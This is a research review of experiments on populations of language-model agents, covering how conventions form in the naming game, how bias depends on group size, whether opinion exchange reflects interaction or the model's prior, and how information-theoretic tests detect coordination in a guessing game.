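Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the published results can't distinguish agents that organise themselves from agents that reproduce what they have read. Replacing letters with random strings doesn't help, because the agents can still recognise the game from its payoffs. Only an entirely new game would help, but researchers would have no human results to compare it with. They add that people have a milder form of the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

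Flint Ashery and colleagues make four main points in reply.

They note first that several models, asked five times each whether the opponent was one player or a whole population, always answered one player. Research on the naming game is nearly all about populations, so they take this as a sign that the models were not drawing on that research. But the prompt says that there are two players, and the models may only have been repeating it. The answers do show that an agent needn't have general agreement in mind when it picks a letter.

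They also argue that the advice the models give would prevent general agreement. According to GPT-4.1, rational players "lock in" to their first successful choice. In a population, different pairs would lock in to different names. After one encounter, the agents roughly followed a more flexible strategy, keeping their name after a match and taking their partner's name after a mismatch. This doesn't produce agreement either, at least not directly. When an agent that says Q meets one that says M, they swap names, so the number of agents using each name stays the same. Only departures from the strategy can change the totals. So the models' textbook advice doesn't explain why the populations converged, and the explanation has to include how agents weigh several past encounters.

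Third, committed minorities can overturn a convention. This rules out a script that ends in a fixed convention, since agents following one would ignore the minority. It doesn't rule out a learned strategy, because an agent playing for points should say Q to a partner that keeps saying Q. Under the swapping strategy, a single committed agent would be enough, because it converts every agent saying M that it meets and never changes itself. Most of the populations held out against more than one, so their agents must also have given weight to older encounters.

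Llama-3.1-70B populations sometimes switched from Q to M with no committed agents present. Agents that had only learned to stick with the winning convention would not do this. However, these populations had not reached Q by themselves. The researchers had filled every agent's memory with Q, and in 40 ordinary runs no population of this model ended on Q. The switch shows how strongly the model's responses favour M, but it is weaker evidence of how a convention might break down after a population forms it without intervention.

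Data leakage could explain convergence, which the rules of the game nearly guarantee anyway, but it can't easily explain collective bias. In the published theory every name is equally likely to win, so a model that reproduced the theory would show no favourite, and nothing written about the naming game could have taught a model to prefer M to Q. The bias is therefore hard to reconcile with Barrie and Törnberg's claim, in the abstract of their critique as posted in May 2025, that the models "simply reproduce conventions they already encountered". The bias may well come from training in a broader sense, since training made the model respond unevenly to the two letters, but that would make it part of the model prior rather than leakage of the experiment.

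An agent can also recognise a game without acting on that knowledge. The preprint's supplement reports that agents sometimes accepted a loss to harm their partner, the opposite of what models advise when asked. To test whether recognition drives the agents' choices, a researcher has to change which choice is right and see whether the agents switch to it.

### Changing the payoffs and the list

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve open models. The clearest case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any lower offer earned more than accepting it. Only one model,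 the only one trained to reason, used 40 as its threshold. Another, Qwen3-32B, began rejecting offers of up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37, which earned it fewer points than rejecting them. Its threshold was close to the human one. Remembered results can therefore drive a model's choices in a game with a famous human answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already made this point about the ultimatum game, and had chosen the naming game because it has no such answer.

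Bin Tareaf also ran a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions in most runs, often so fast that there seemed to be no negotiation. But every agent had received the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, seven of the eight models tested still converged every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth converged in only two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long. Part of the speed was therefore an artifact of the shared order, which Ashery and colleagues had avoided by shuffling the names.

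Even with shuffled lists, the populations converged between 2 and 28 times faster than the rule-only game. Bin Tareaf attributes this to preferences for particular names that all copies of a model share. The wording and layout of the prompt also affected whether conventions formed. Phi-3 formed them in 90 per cent of runs when the agent's personality was written as a sentence, but never when it was laid out as a table. Llama-3.1-8B went from never forming a convention to always forming one when the agents were given a self-interested personality. The thresholds for committed minorities varied here too. A minority of 20 per cent was enough to overturn the convention with some models, but with two others even 40 per cent, the most Bin Tareaf tried, was not.

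### From one group size to many

Ashery and colleagues compared single agents with populations of 24. A different population size might have given a different result, and in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how the result depends on size. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on Ashery and colleagues' 2025 experiment.

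Live models are too slow for large populations, so the team recorded the model's word probabilities in advance. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The team prompted the model once for each history and stored the probability it assigned to each word in a table. In the simulation, an agent looks up its history in the table and draws a word at random with the stored probabilities. The team could then run populations of many thousands and repeat each run 1,000 times.

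They checked the shortcut against live models. For one model and word pair, with a memory of three encounters, the stored and live choices differed significantly for 4 of 64 histories, and chance alone would produce about 3 at the 5 per cent level. In three comparisons with live populations, the share of runs won by each word also agreed closely.

Flint and colleagues tested four models, Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, on eleven pairs of words with social meaning. In populations of 24, they found three patterns:

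| Pattern | What happens | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Agents lean towards a word, and the population chooses it more often than a single agent would | American, Mexican |
| Creation | Agents have no preference at first, but the population favours one word | White, African |
| Reversal | Agents lean towards one word, and the population favours the other | straight, gay |

The rule-only game with a built-in preference produces only the first pattern. Creation and reversal therefore count as evidence that the models respond unevenly to their histories. Both also depend on the model. With "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical first preferences, but populations of two models chose "her" and populations of the other two chose "his". The words served as labels in a matching game, so these results don't mean that groups of agents become more or less prejudiced.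 Flint and colleagues make no claim about which outcome is desirable.

The team then varied the number of agents. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but "African" won 59.9 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72.0 per cent with 10, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. With every model and pair, one word won more often as the population grew, until it won every run that reached agreement. This took only 2 agents for Llama with the pair "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

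Comparing one agent with a group of a single size would have missed much of this. Llama agents lean towards "straight", and only populations of 6 or more reverse this preference. Tests on groups of 4 alone would have missed the reversal, while groups of 24 alone would not have shown that it depends on size. NERDS, one author's research group, describes the number of agents as a decisive factor in what a group settles on. The sweep also separates the effect of having a partner from the effect of group size. A bias that is already complete with 2 agents, as with "short" and "tall", requires interaction but not a larger group.

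### The mean-field prediction

Flint and colleagues explain the effect of size with an equation for an infinitely large population, where luck averages out. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, meaning one particular history. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

An agent in state i meets a partner in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that this encounter leaves the first agent in state k, and it follows from the stored choices. The term −xₖ accounts for agents leaving their old state whenever they meet someone. If everyone starts with an empty memory, the equation allows only one course of events, and so one outcome.

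A simplified case shows how a tiny bias can decide that outcome. Let agents remember only the last name they heard, let x be the share who last heard M, and let everyone repeat what they last heard. An agent's next partner says M with probability x, so dx/dt = −x + x = 0, and the shares never change. Now let agents who last heard Q say M one time in a hundred. The chance of hearing M rises to x + 0.01(1 − x), which gives

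dx/dt = 0.01(1 − x)

This is positive until every agent has heard M last. In an infinite population, M always wins, however slight the bias. In a group of six, a few chance encounters can bring everyone to Q first, and the researcher would record an agreement on Q. Chance matters less as the group grows, so the results get closer to the equation's.

The equation also shows which agreements can last. If a few agents stray from the agreed word, the agreement is stable if their share then shrinks and unstable if it grows. According to the 2025 preprint of the same study, agreement on "White" is unstable in Llama populations, so a large population can't maintain it. In GPT-4o populations, agreement on either "White" or "African" is stable, but "African" always wins in large populations that start with empty memories, because that starting state leads to it. For Llama and the pair "less" and "more",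 neither agreement is stable, and large populations never settle on one word.

These results assume that all agents run on the same model and that any two can meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the stored choices to study agents that can meet only their neighbours in a network. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. One word again won more often as groups grew, but the team has not yet established whether reversals occur in this version.

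### Whose bias is it?

Ariel Flint Ashery said in City St George's announcement of the first experiment that what the agents do together "can't be reduced to what they do alone" (*Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*). Whether that is true depends on what counts as acting alone.

An agent's first choice does not predict the group's, and neither do its responses to a single encounter. For Llama-3.1-70B, those responses lean very slightly towards Q if all histories are equally common, but the population settles on M. Researchers who check only the first choice will miss the bias. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), for example, tests for favourite letters with 2,000 prompts that contain no history. This is a sensible precaution, but a model can pass the test and still favour a letter once it has a history.

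But the stored choices that Flint and colleagues used came from one model answering one prompt at a time, with no other agent involved. These choices and the rule for pairing agents were enough to predict what whole populations did. In this sense the bias can be reduced to the individual model, which responds unevenly to certain histories. A researcher could find this unevenness by showing a single agent invented histories.

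Interaction creates the histories that agents respond to. An agent's tendency to respond in a particular way to two failures in a row has no effect until it has met other agents. How often such failures occur depends on the other agents and how many there are. It therefore seems most accurate to call the outcome collective, even though the tendency belongs to the individual agent. This is what Ferrarotti and colleagues call "second-order emergence", with the advantage that researchers have measured the individual tendencies here.

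The populations may still not have formed conventions in the usual sense. People drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others, and either side would have worked in all of them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) makes this a requirement for norms. Different populations must be able to settle on different behaviour under similar conditions, and a stable alternative that no population ever reaches doesn't count. Claude's populations meet this requirement, since they chose M 26 times and Q 14 times. Llama-3.1-70B's populations chose M all 40 times and show no sign of meeting it. GPT-4o's agents meet it in groups of 10 but not in groups of 1,000, although the model, prompt and payoffs are the same.

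## Opinion exchange: consensus or the model's prior

No letter in the naming game is more correct than another, so agents that agree on one can't be recalling the right answer. Questions of fact are different, because the model already has an answer. If ten agents discuss whether the Earth is flat and all end up denying it, the final consensus doesn't show whether they persuaded one another or each dropped its assigned opinion and went back to what the model would have said anyway.

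### Tweets about settled questions

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) met this problem early, in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. Ten GPT-3.5 agents played people of different ages, jobs and politics. Each started with an opinion between −2 (strongly against a claim) and +2 (strongly in favour). At each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet about the claim, and the other read it and described its current belief, which a separate language model scored on the same scale. All 15 topics were questions with known answers, such as whether the Earth is flat, whether Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and whether fire is hot.

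In most runs, opinions were evenly spread at the start, with an average of 0. By the end, the average over all topics was −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones, so the agents had moved closer to the truth. They had also moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling from 1.49 to 0.60 for false claims and 0.66 for true ones.

Chuang and colleagues found that agents also drifted towards the accurate answer when asked for their opinions repeatedly without being able to communicate, so the researchers did not credit the drift to persuasion. The prompts may have contributed, since they asked each agent for its "honest belief", which could have encouraged the model to abandon its role.

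The team then changed the starting opinions on global warming.

| Claim under discussion | Opinions at the start | Average at the start | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is a hoax | Evenly spread | 0 | −2.0 |
| Warming is a hoax | All strongly agree | +2 | −1.3 |
| Warming is real | Evenly spread | 0 | +2.0 |
| Warming is real | All strongly disagree | −2 | −1.2 |

Chuang and colleagues concluded that agents were drawn towards the truth whatever opinions they started with. In the second row, the agents gave up the hoax theory although none had rejected it at the start, which supports this conclusion. But the agents in the fourth row started with the same false belief, worded differently, and largely kept it. GPT-3.5 seems to have been more likely to deny a false claim than to affirm a true one. When two of the ten agents accepted warming from the start, the group did come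 to accept it, so hearing from other agents probably mattered in that case. The evidence is thin, however, because the team repeated its main global-warming experiment only three times.

### How much one agent moves another

In 2026, a single researcher reanalysed the 2023 result using two measurements from new experiments on five newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max. Agents stated their opinions as numbers from 0 to 100. The flat Earth was the only topic carried over from the 2023 study.

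The first measurement, the coupling gain, is the slope of an agent's new opinion against a neighbour's stated opinion:

γ = change in the agent's new opinion / change in the neighbour's stated opinion

Suppose an agent answers 47 when its neighbour says 40, and 53 when the same neighbour says 60 and the rest of the prompt is unchanged. The agent's answer changed by 6 points and the neighbour's by 20, so γ is 0.3. If the model also tends to lower its answer by 5 points whenever anyone asks again, the two answers become 42 and 48, and γ is still 0.3. Comparing the agent's opinions before and after the message would mix the neighbour's influence with the model's own drift.

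The five models had coupling gains between 0.15 and 0.43. Over 20 repetitions, the differences between models were much larger than the uncertainty, and rewording the prompt had little effect. Agents therefore responded to one another, but moved less than half as far as their neighbour did.

The researcher then replaced the neighbour's opinion with an impersonal number, which moved the agents about as much. People show a similar effect, called anchoring. In a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, described in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), people gave higher estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after seeing the number 65 than after seeing 10. *Anchors in the Machine* also found varying degrees of anchoring in language models.

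The impersonal-anchor control limits the conclusions that the coupling gain can support. Agents may have treated a neighbour's opinion as just another number in the prompt, giving no weight to the fact that someone held it. But when the number comes from another agent, agents are still influencing each other, and a group can reach agreement this way. The result may also depend on how the prompt describes the neighbour. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to advice labelled as coming from human experts than to advice labelled as coming from other language models.

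### The starting-point test

The second measurement is how much the group's final average opinion depends on its initial average. A researcher runs the group several times from different initial averages, then fits a line to the final averages plotted against the initial ones. If agents only average one another's opinions, a group that starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher, and the slope is 1. If the model's prior determines the outcome, every group ends at the same average, and the slope is 0.

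The reanalysis derives this from a standard model of opinion change, with a pull towards the model prior added:

xᵢ(t+1) = γ × (average opinion of i's neighbours at t) + (1 − γ − η) × xᵢ(0) + η × p

Here xᵢ is agent i's opinion, p is the model prior and η is the strength of its pull. Suppose every agent has as much influence on others as they have on it. Averaging over the group then gives the same average opinion m for agents and for neighbours, and once opinions have settled,

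m = γm + (1 − γ − η)m₀ + ηp

where m₀ is the initial average. Solving for m gives

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, with κ = η / (1 − γ)

The slope is 1 − κ, and the group's average moves by κ(p − m₀).

In the clearest example, agents estimate what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, which is about 71. With one model, groups whose starting averages were 15 and 90 both ended near 71, so the slope was close to 0. With another model, both sets of groups stayed near their starting averages, so the slope was close to 1.

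The water question also avoids a problem with the flat Earth question, where the model's prior is at the bottom of the scale. There, any downward shift, whatever its cause, would leave all the groups together near 0. On the water question, one group has to rise and the other has to fall to reach 71, and neither is stopped by the end of the scale.

A slope near 1 does not by itself show that agents averaged their opinions. If η is 0, the slope is 1 for any γ, even when γ is also 0 and every agent ignores the others. To tell these cases apart, a researcher also has to check whether the agents' opinions moved closer together.

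Interaction may have had an effect even when the slope is low. With a pull of η = 0.1, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises κ from 0.125 to 0.5, so the group moves halfway to the model prior instead of an eighth of the way. Agents that listen more to their neighbours give less weight to their own starting opinions, and those neighbours are also drifting towards the prior. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) similarly traces biased agreement to individual bias and conformity acting together.

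### Settled facts and debatable claims

On settled facts, the reanalysis found that the model prior could decide the result, though not with every model. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude's groups had a slope of −0.07, so their starting opinions made almost no difference. Claude rated the claim about 2 when asked alone, and the groups' average started at about 48, so the formula predicts a shift of about −46 points. The measured shift was −46.2. On debatable claims, the final average followed the initial one, as it would if agents were averaging their opinions.

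Other experiments cast doubt on the result for debatable claims. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss subjects such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work in ordinary prose for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached consensus, but the opinion they settled on was hard to predict from their starting opinions. A forecast based on averaging placed the final opinion in the right category (for, neutral or against) 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism tended to end in favour.

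The two results may differ because the discussions differed in length. In the reanalysis, Claude and GPT agents started each round from their latest opinion and gave almost no weight to their first one. If such agents also move a fraction η of the way to the model prior in every round, the slope after t rounds is (1 − η)ᵗ. With η = 0.03, the slope is 0.89 after 4 rounds, the length of the prose discussions in the reanalysis, and 0.09 after 80. A weak pull toward the prior could therefore look like averaging in a short experiment but largely determine the final opinions in a long one. The models and the form of the messages also differed, so this explanation would need to be tested separately.

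Yazici and colleagues also found good evidence of interaction. Disagreement halved faster in better-connected networks, and the halving time closely matched what averaging theory predicts. If each agent had been drifting to the model's prior on its own, the halving time would have been the same in every network. Contact between agents apparently determined how fast they converged on an opinion that depended on the model and topic.

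Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, estimated how much neighbours and the model's prior each influenced opinions in networks of 30 agents that posted about climate change, vaccines and gun control. They fitted equations that could include an agent's current opinion, its first opinion, its neighbours' opinions and a fixed opinion shared by all agents. Adding the fixed opinion reduced the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88 per cent. On gun control, neighbours' opinions had a weight of 0.004 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.289 for the fixed opinion. For Gemma 3, the weights were almost equal, at 0.165 and 0.172. The fixed opinion also includes effects of the prompt and errors in scoring the posts, so it isn't a pure measure of the model's prior.

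### Priors that are not knowledge

A more direct way to test the influence of training is to change it. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement from strong denial to strong support. In conversations between two agents, the opinion each copy drifted towards shifted in the direction of its fine-tuning. The copy trained on the strongest denial drifted towards denial, but the other models in the comparison did not, even when assigned the same opinion.

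Brockers and colleagues also asked each question in a positive and a negated form. Some models tended to agree with both, so part of an apparent opinion can be a tendency to agree. Across six models, the pull towards a topic's usual answer was generally the strongest influence. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent's influence tended to be at least as strong, partly because these models changed their opinions little overall.

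A model's tendency to say yes can lead a whole population to believe something false. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small open models changed their confidence in 45 claims after a message from a peer, then used these responses to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. The starting-point slope was close to 0 for three models and between 0.17 and 0.49 for four others. With four of the eight models, most populations came to believe false claims, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory.

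Live groups of 12 agents showed the same pattern. Their average confidence in false claims ended at 0.73 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 with Gemma-3-4B, but at only 0.14 with Llama-3.1-8B. In the two smallest models, messages raised confidence in true and false claims by nearly the same amount, so these agents were not recalling facts. Like the agents that favoured M in the naming game, they tended to respond in a particular way, and repeated exchanges turned that tendency into a group outcome.

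### Polarisation

None of the five models in the reanalysis polarised by default. To test for polarisation, the researcher measured a backfire coefficient β, which is positive if agents move away from opponents' opinions and negative if they move towards them. For two equal camps whose average opinions are δ points apart,

δ(t+1) = (1 + 2γβa) × δ(t)

where a is the share of an agent's neighbours who belong to the other camp. With γ = 0.3, a = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the gap grows by 15 per cent a round, and a gap of 10 points reaches about 40 after ten rounds. With β = −0.5, it shrinks to about 2. The researcher found no positive β in any of the five models, and their groups polarised only when the experiment induced it.

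Chuang and colleagues also produced lasting disagreement by telling some agents to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". The standard deviation of opinions started at 1.49 and ended at 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones, so most of this "fragmentation" was the original disagreement, which the agents had been told to preserve. A wider audit of social simulations checks for leading prompts of this kind.

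Dhayalkar found that between 5 and 24 per cent of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer. This may not contradict the finding about backfire, because Dhayalkar measured these moves from the agent's previous answer. If an agent at 50 per cent hears a peer say 80 and then answers 45, the peer's message may have caused the drop, or the agent may have been drifting down anyway. The coupling gain avoids this ambiguity by comparing the agent's answers to different messages.

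Polarisation can also arise without repulsion, if agents hear mainly from those who agree with them. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reports that agents in such conditions moved towards extreme positions. According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Piao and colleagues observed polarisation in networks that thousands of agents had formed themselves. The reanalysis assigned each agent its neighbours, so its result doesn't cover agents that choose whom to listen to.

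### From one neighbour to a group

The coupling gain measured on one pair of agents does not predict what a group will do, and ranking models by it can even put them in the wrong order. DeepSeek's agents responded most strongly to a single neighbour's number, but their opinions stayed apart in discussions among six agents writing prose. Groups on Gemini and Qwen also stayed split, while those on Claude and GPT converged.

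The researcher traced the difference to two changes. Five neighbours together had about three times as much influence as one, and switching from bare numbers to prose raised the influence on GPT's agents and lowered it on DeepSeek's. A better predictor therefore had to be measured under the conditions of the discussion, with several neighbours expressing a view in prose. This measure, the group pull, was 0.51 for Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.10 for Llama-3.1-70B, although the single-neighbour gains of all eleven open models tested lay between 0.25 and 0.34.

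Across 16 models, those with a stronger group pull ended with less spread in their opinions (r = −0.70, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.87 to −0.48, p = 0.008). The correlation accounts for about half of the variation in spread between models. Mixtral-8x22B was a clear exception, with a strong pull but lasting disagreement. Measuring the group pull is close to running a single round of the discussion it predicts. This makes the measure useful for forecasting, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek's agents follow a single number but resist five arguments.

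These experiments were small, with groups of 6 to 10 agents that ran for only a few rounds, and most tests of starting points used short numerical answers. The researcher repeated the water experiment three times, the flat-Earth experiment ten times and most other starting-point tests five times. Yazici and colleagues and Dhayalkar independently found low sensitivity to starting opinions, but the claim that agents average their opinions on debatable questions has much weaker support.

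### When the prior is right

The reanalysis calls a pull towards the model's prior an artifact, even when the prior is true. That label is reasonable if the claim is that discussion produced the consensus, but less so if the claim is only that the group corrects false beliefs. Ten geographers told to begin by defending 15 per cent would also end near 71 per cent, and the starting-point test would give them a slope of 0. Their agreement would not be spurious, but they would not have learned the answer from the discussion. Chuang and colleagues themselves attributed the drift to the model, not to discussion.

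The distinction matters when people use groups of agents to improve answers. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) gave groups of three agents a list of symptoms and had them discuss the diagnosis for five rounds. In many runs, an agent's confidence in the correct disease rose above the highest value any agent had held at the start. Averaging can't produce this rise, because an average never exceeds its largest input.

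A group of people can become more confident than any member was at first by pooling separate evidence, as when two doctors have each noticed a different symptom. Here, the three agents had the same symptoms and ran on the same model, so they had little separate evidence to pool. Pokharel and Dantu instead propose that each agent has a hidden internal belief that keeps pulling on its stated opinion. To test this, they estimated the hidden beliefs from some runs and used them to predict changes of opinion in another run. For Llama-3.1-70B, the method explained 44 per cent of the variation, compared with about 5 per cent for averaging. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse.

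Even for Llama, finding a hidden belief doesn't show whether the discussion was needed to bring it out. In a suitable null model, each agent could reconsider the same symptoms alone for five rounds, much as Zheng and colleagues had agents write without a partner. If confidence in the right disease rose as much, the benefit would be due to the extra rounds of thought.

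## The guessing game: coordination against shuffled records

Copies of one model agree easily, so their agreement is weak evidence of interaction. Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) used a game in which copies that all do the same thing usually fail. To tell coordinated groups from agents that merely played side by side, Riedl compared each group's record of guesses with randomly shuffled versions of that record.

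### Ten agents and one total

In every round, ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50. The harness adds up the guesses and reports to every agent whether the total was too high or too low compared with a hidden target. The group succeeds when the total equals the target. Agents can't exchange messages or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many others are playing. Each prompt shows only the agent's own past guesses and the feedback, so one agent can influence another only by changing the total.

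On the project's web page, Riedl gives an example with a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the total is 60, which is too high, and they can go back and forth forever. They succeed if five guess 5 and the other five guess 6, but nobody tells them which agents should guess which number.

The main experiment had 600 groups, all running on GPT-4.1, under three randomly assigned prompts.

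| Condition | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Plain | The rules, the agent's history, and advice to guess the midpoint of the range that remains |
| Persona | The same, plus an invented character, such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin |
| Theory of mind | The same as Persona, plus an instruction to consider what the others might guess |

The advice about midpoints makes the game harder. Ten agents that follow it exactly will always make the same guess as each other, so their total can only be a multiple of ten. In a preliminary experiment with 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents and a shorter prompt, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's answers more random, raised the odds by about 50 per cent. This is consistent with groups needing their members to differ.

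### Information that no agent carries alone

Riedl's measures come from information theory, in which the uncertainty of a quantity Y is its entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is their parity, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

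| X₁ | X₂ | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Given either value of X₁, the parity is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X₁; Y) = 0. The same is true of X₂. Together the two coins determine the parity, so they jointly carry 1 bit about it. Synergy is information that sources carry jointly but that none of them carries alone.

Most cases are mixed. The information that two sources carry about a target can be split into four parts:

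I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

Redundancy is the information that either source could supply without the other. Measurements of mutual information give only three equations for four unknowns (redundancy, synergy and the unique information from each source), so a researcher has to add a rule for calculating one of them, and the choice of rule affects the answer. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) gives the example of a target that is 1 only when both coins are 1. Together the coins carry 0.811 bits about the target, and each alone carries 0.311. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. A stricter definition of synergy counts only information that could be disclosed without revealing anything about either coin, and gives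 0.311 bits.

To apply this to a group, Riedl treated the agents' present guesses as the sources and the group's next state as the target. He first subtracted an equal share of the hidden target number from each guess, then sorted the results into a higher and a lower half. Riedl's first measure, emergence capacity, is the synergy that two agents' present states carry about the next states of both. He calculated it for every pair and took the median.

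The second measure, the practical criterion, concerns the group's error V, which is the total minus the target:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁), summed over all agents k

S is positive when the present error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate contributions added together. Redundancy between agents lowers S sharply. Suppose ten agents all swing between high and low in step. The present error then predicts the next one perfectly, which gives 1 bit, but each agent also gives 1 bit, so S is 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative value as inconclusive.

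For groups of three agents, I₃ is the information that their current states together carry about the next error, and G₃ is I₃ minus the information carried by the most informative pair among them.

### Two ways to shuffle

The record of a game can be written as a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. The row shuffle randomly reassigns the ten guesses in each row among the agents, separately for every round. Each round keeps its total, so the history of the group's error stays the same, but the link between agents and their guesses is lost. If one agent had always guessed low while another guessed high, the shuffled record would no longer show it. A real record that scores higher than nearly all its row shuffles is therefore evidence of stable differences between agents.

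The column shuffle breaks up the order in time. Riedl describes it in two ways, and they rule out different things.

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Every round's guesses and total | Which agent made which guess |
| Column, with each agent's guesses shifted in time | Each agent's own sequence | Which guesses the agents made in the same round |
| Column, with blocks of two rounds reordered for all agents together | Guesses made in the same round, and the order within each block | The order of the blocks |

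Like the neutral shadows of artificial-life research, these shuffles show what chance would produce, but they can be made from just a finished record, without a second population. To get a p-value, Riedl shuffled each record 200 times, recalculated the measure each time, and compared the results with the real value. If 4 of the 200 shuffled records score at least as high as the real one, p is 0.02. Riedl then combined the p-values from all the groups with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. In a separate test, Riedl subtracted the median shuffled value from each group's real value and checked whether the differences tended to be above zero.

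The main tests used the block version, which leaves a problem. Suppose two agents have no effect on each other, and each stays in its present state, high or low, nine times in ten. Each agent's state carries 0.53 bits about its own next state and nothing about the other's, so together they carry 1.06 bits about the pair. The common rule counts 0.53 of this as redundancy and the remaining 0.53 as synergy. Riedl's main rule for redundancy gives the same result. The practical criterion can also be positive for independent agents like these.

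Shifting each agent's guesses separately would expose the mistake, because each agent would keep its habit and the shuffled records would score about as high as the real one. Reordering blocks also breaks up the habits, so the real record could score higher even if the agents never interacted. To deal with this, Riedl removed each agent's linear trend over time before testing. Riedl also built a baseline from naive agents that carry out a fixed binary search, and tested only how the real agents departed from it. Both methods remove much of the regularity in each agent's guesses, but neither would remove a tendency to keep making the same guess.

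### Short records

Many games end within a few dozen rounds, and mutual information estimated from so little data is too high on average. Suppose two agents guess high or low at random, and a researcher records ten transitions between rounds. The pair has four possible states in each round, so there are 16 possible transitions. The true mutual information between successive states is zero, but the usual estimate would average about 0.7 bits, because ten observations can't be spread evenly over 16 possibilities.

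Riedl kept the tables small by using only two categories and mostly pairs of agents, and added half an observation to every cell so that none was empty. Shuffled records are as long as the real one, so they contain much the same bias. This is the main reason for measuring against them instead of against zero. Riedl also repeated the tests with three categories and with a different bias correction.

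A group stops when it succeeds, so groups that fail leave more data and have longer to develop patterns. When Riedl used only the first 15 rounds, the practical criterion was significant in the plain and theory-of-mind conditions and marginal in the persona condition. With only the first ten rounds, it was significant only in the theory-of-mind condition, at p = 0.028.

### What changed with the prompt

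The main results for GPT-4.1 point in different directions.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above its shuffled value | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| I₃ above its shuffled value | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| G₃ | Slightly positive, p = 0.026 | About zero | About zero |

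Chance alone would make about 5 per cent of groups significant, and the share with significant emergence capacity is well above that in every condition. But the share is lowest for the theory-of-mind groups, which Riedl regards as the best coordinated. With three categories instead of two, their emergence capacity was no higher than in the shuffled records (p = 0.991), while in the other two conditions it was still clearly higher. These figures do not support the project page's claim that the theory-of-mind prompt produces "strong, sustained emergence capacity".

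The theory-of-mind prompt did raise I₃. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error in these groups but not in the others. Since G₃ was about zero, a pair of agents predicted the error as well as three did. Riedl concludes that this stability came from pairs of agents aligning with the overall feedback, and calls the result redundant. The prompt therefore made groups more predictable, but there was little sign that it made them more synergistic. Plain groups showed synergy without this stability, so a positive synergy test on its own is poor evidence of teamwork.

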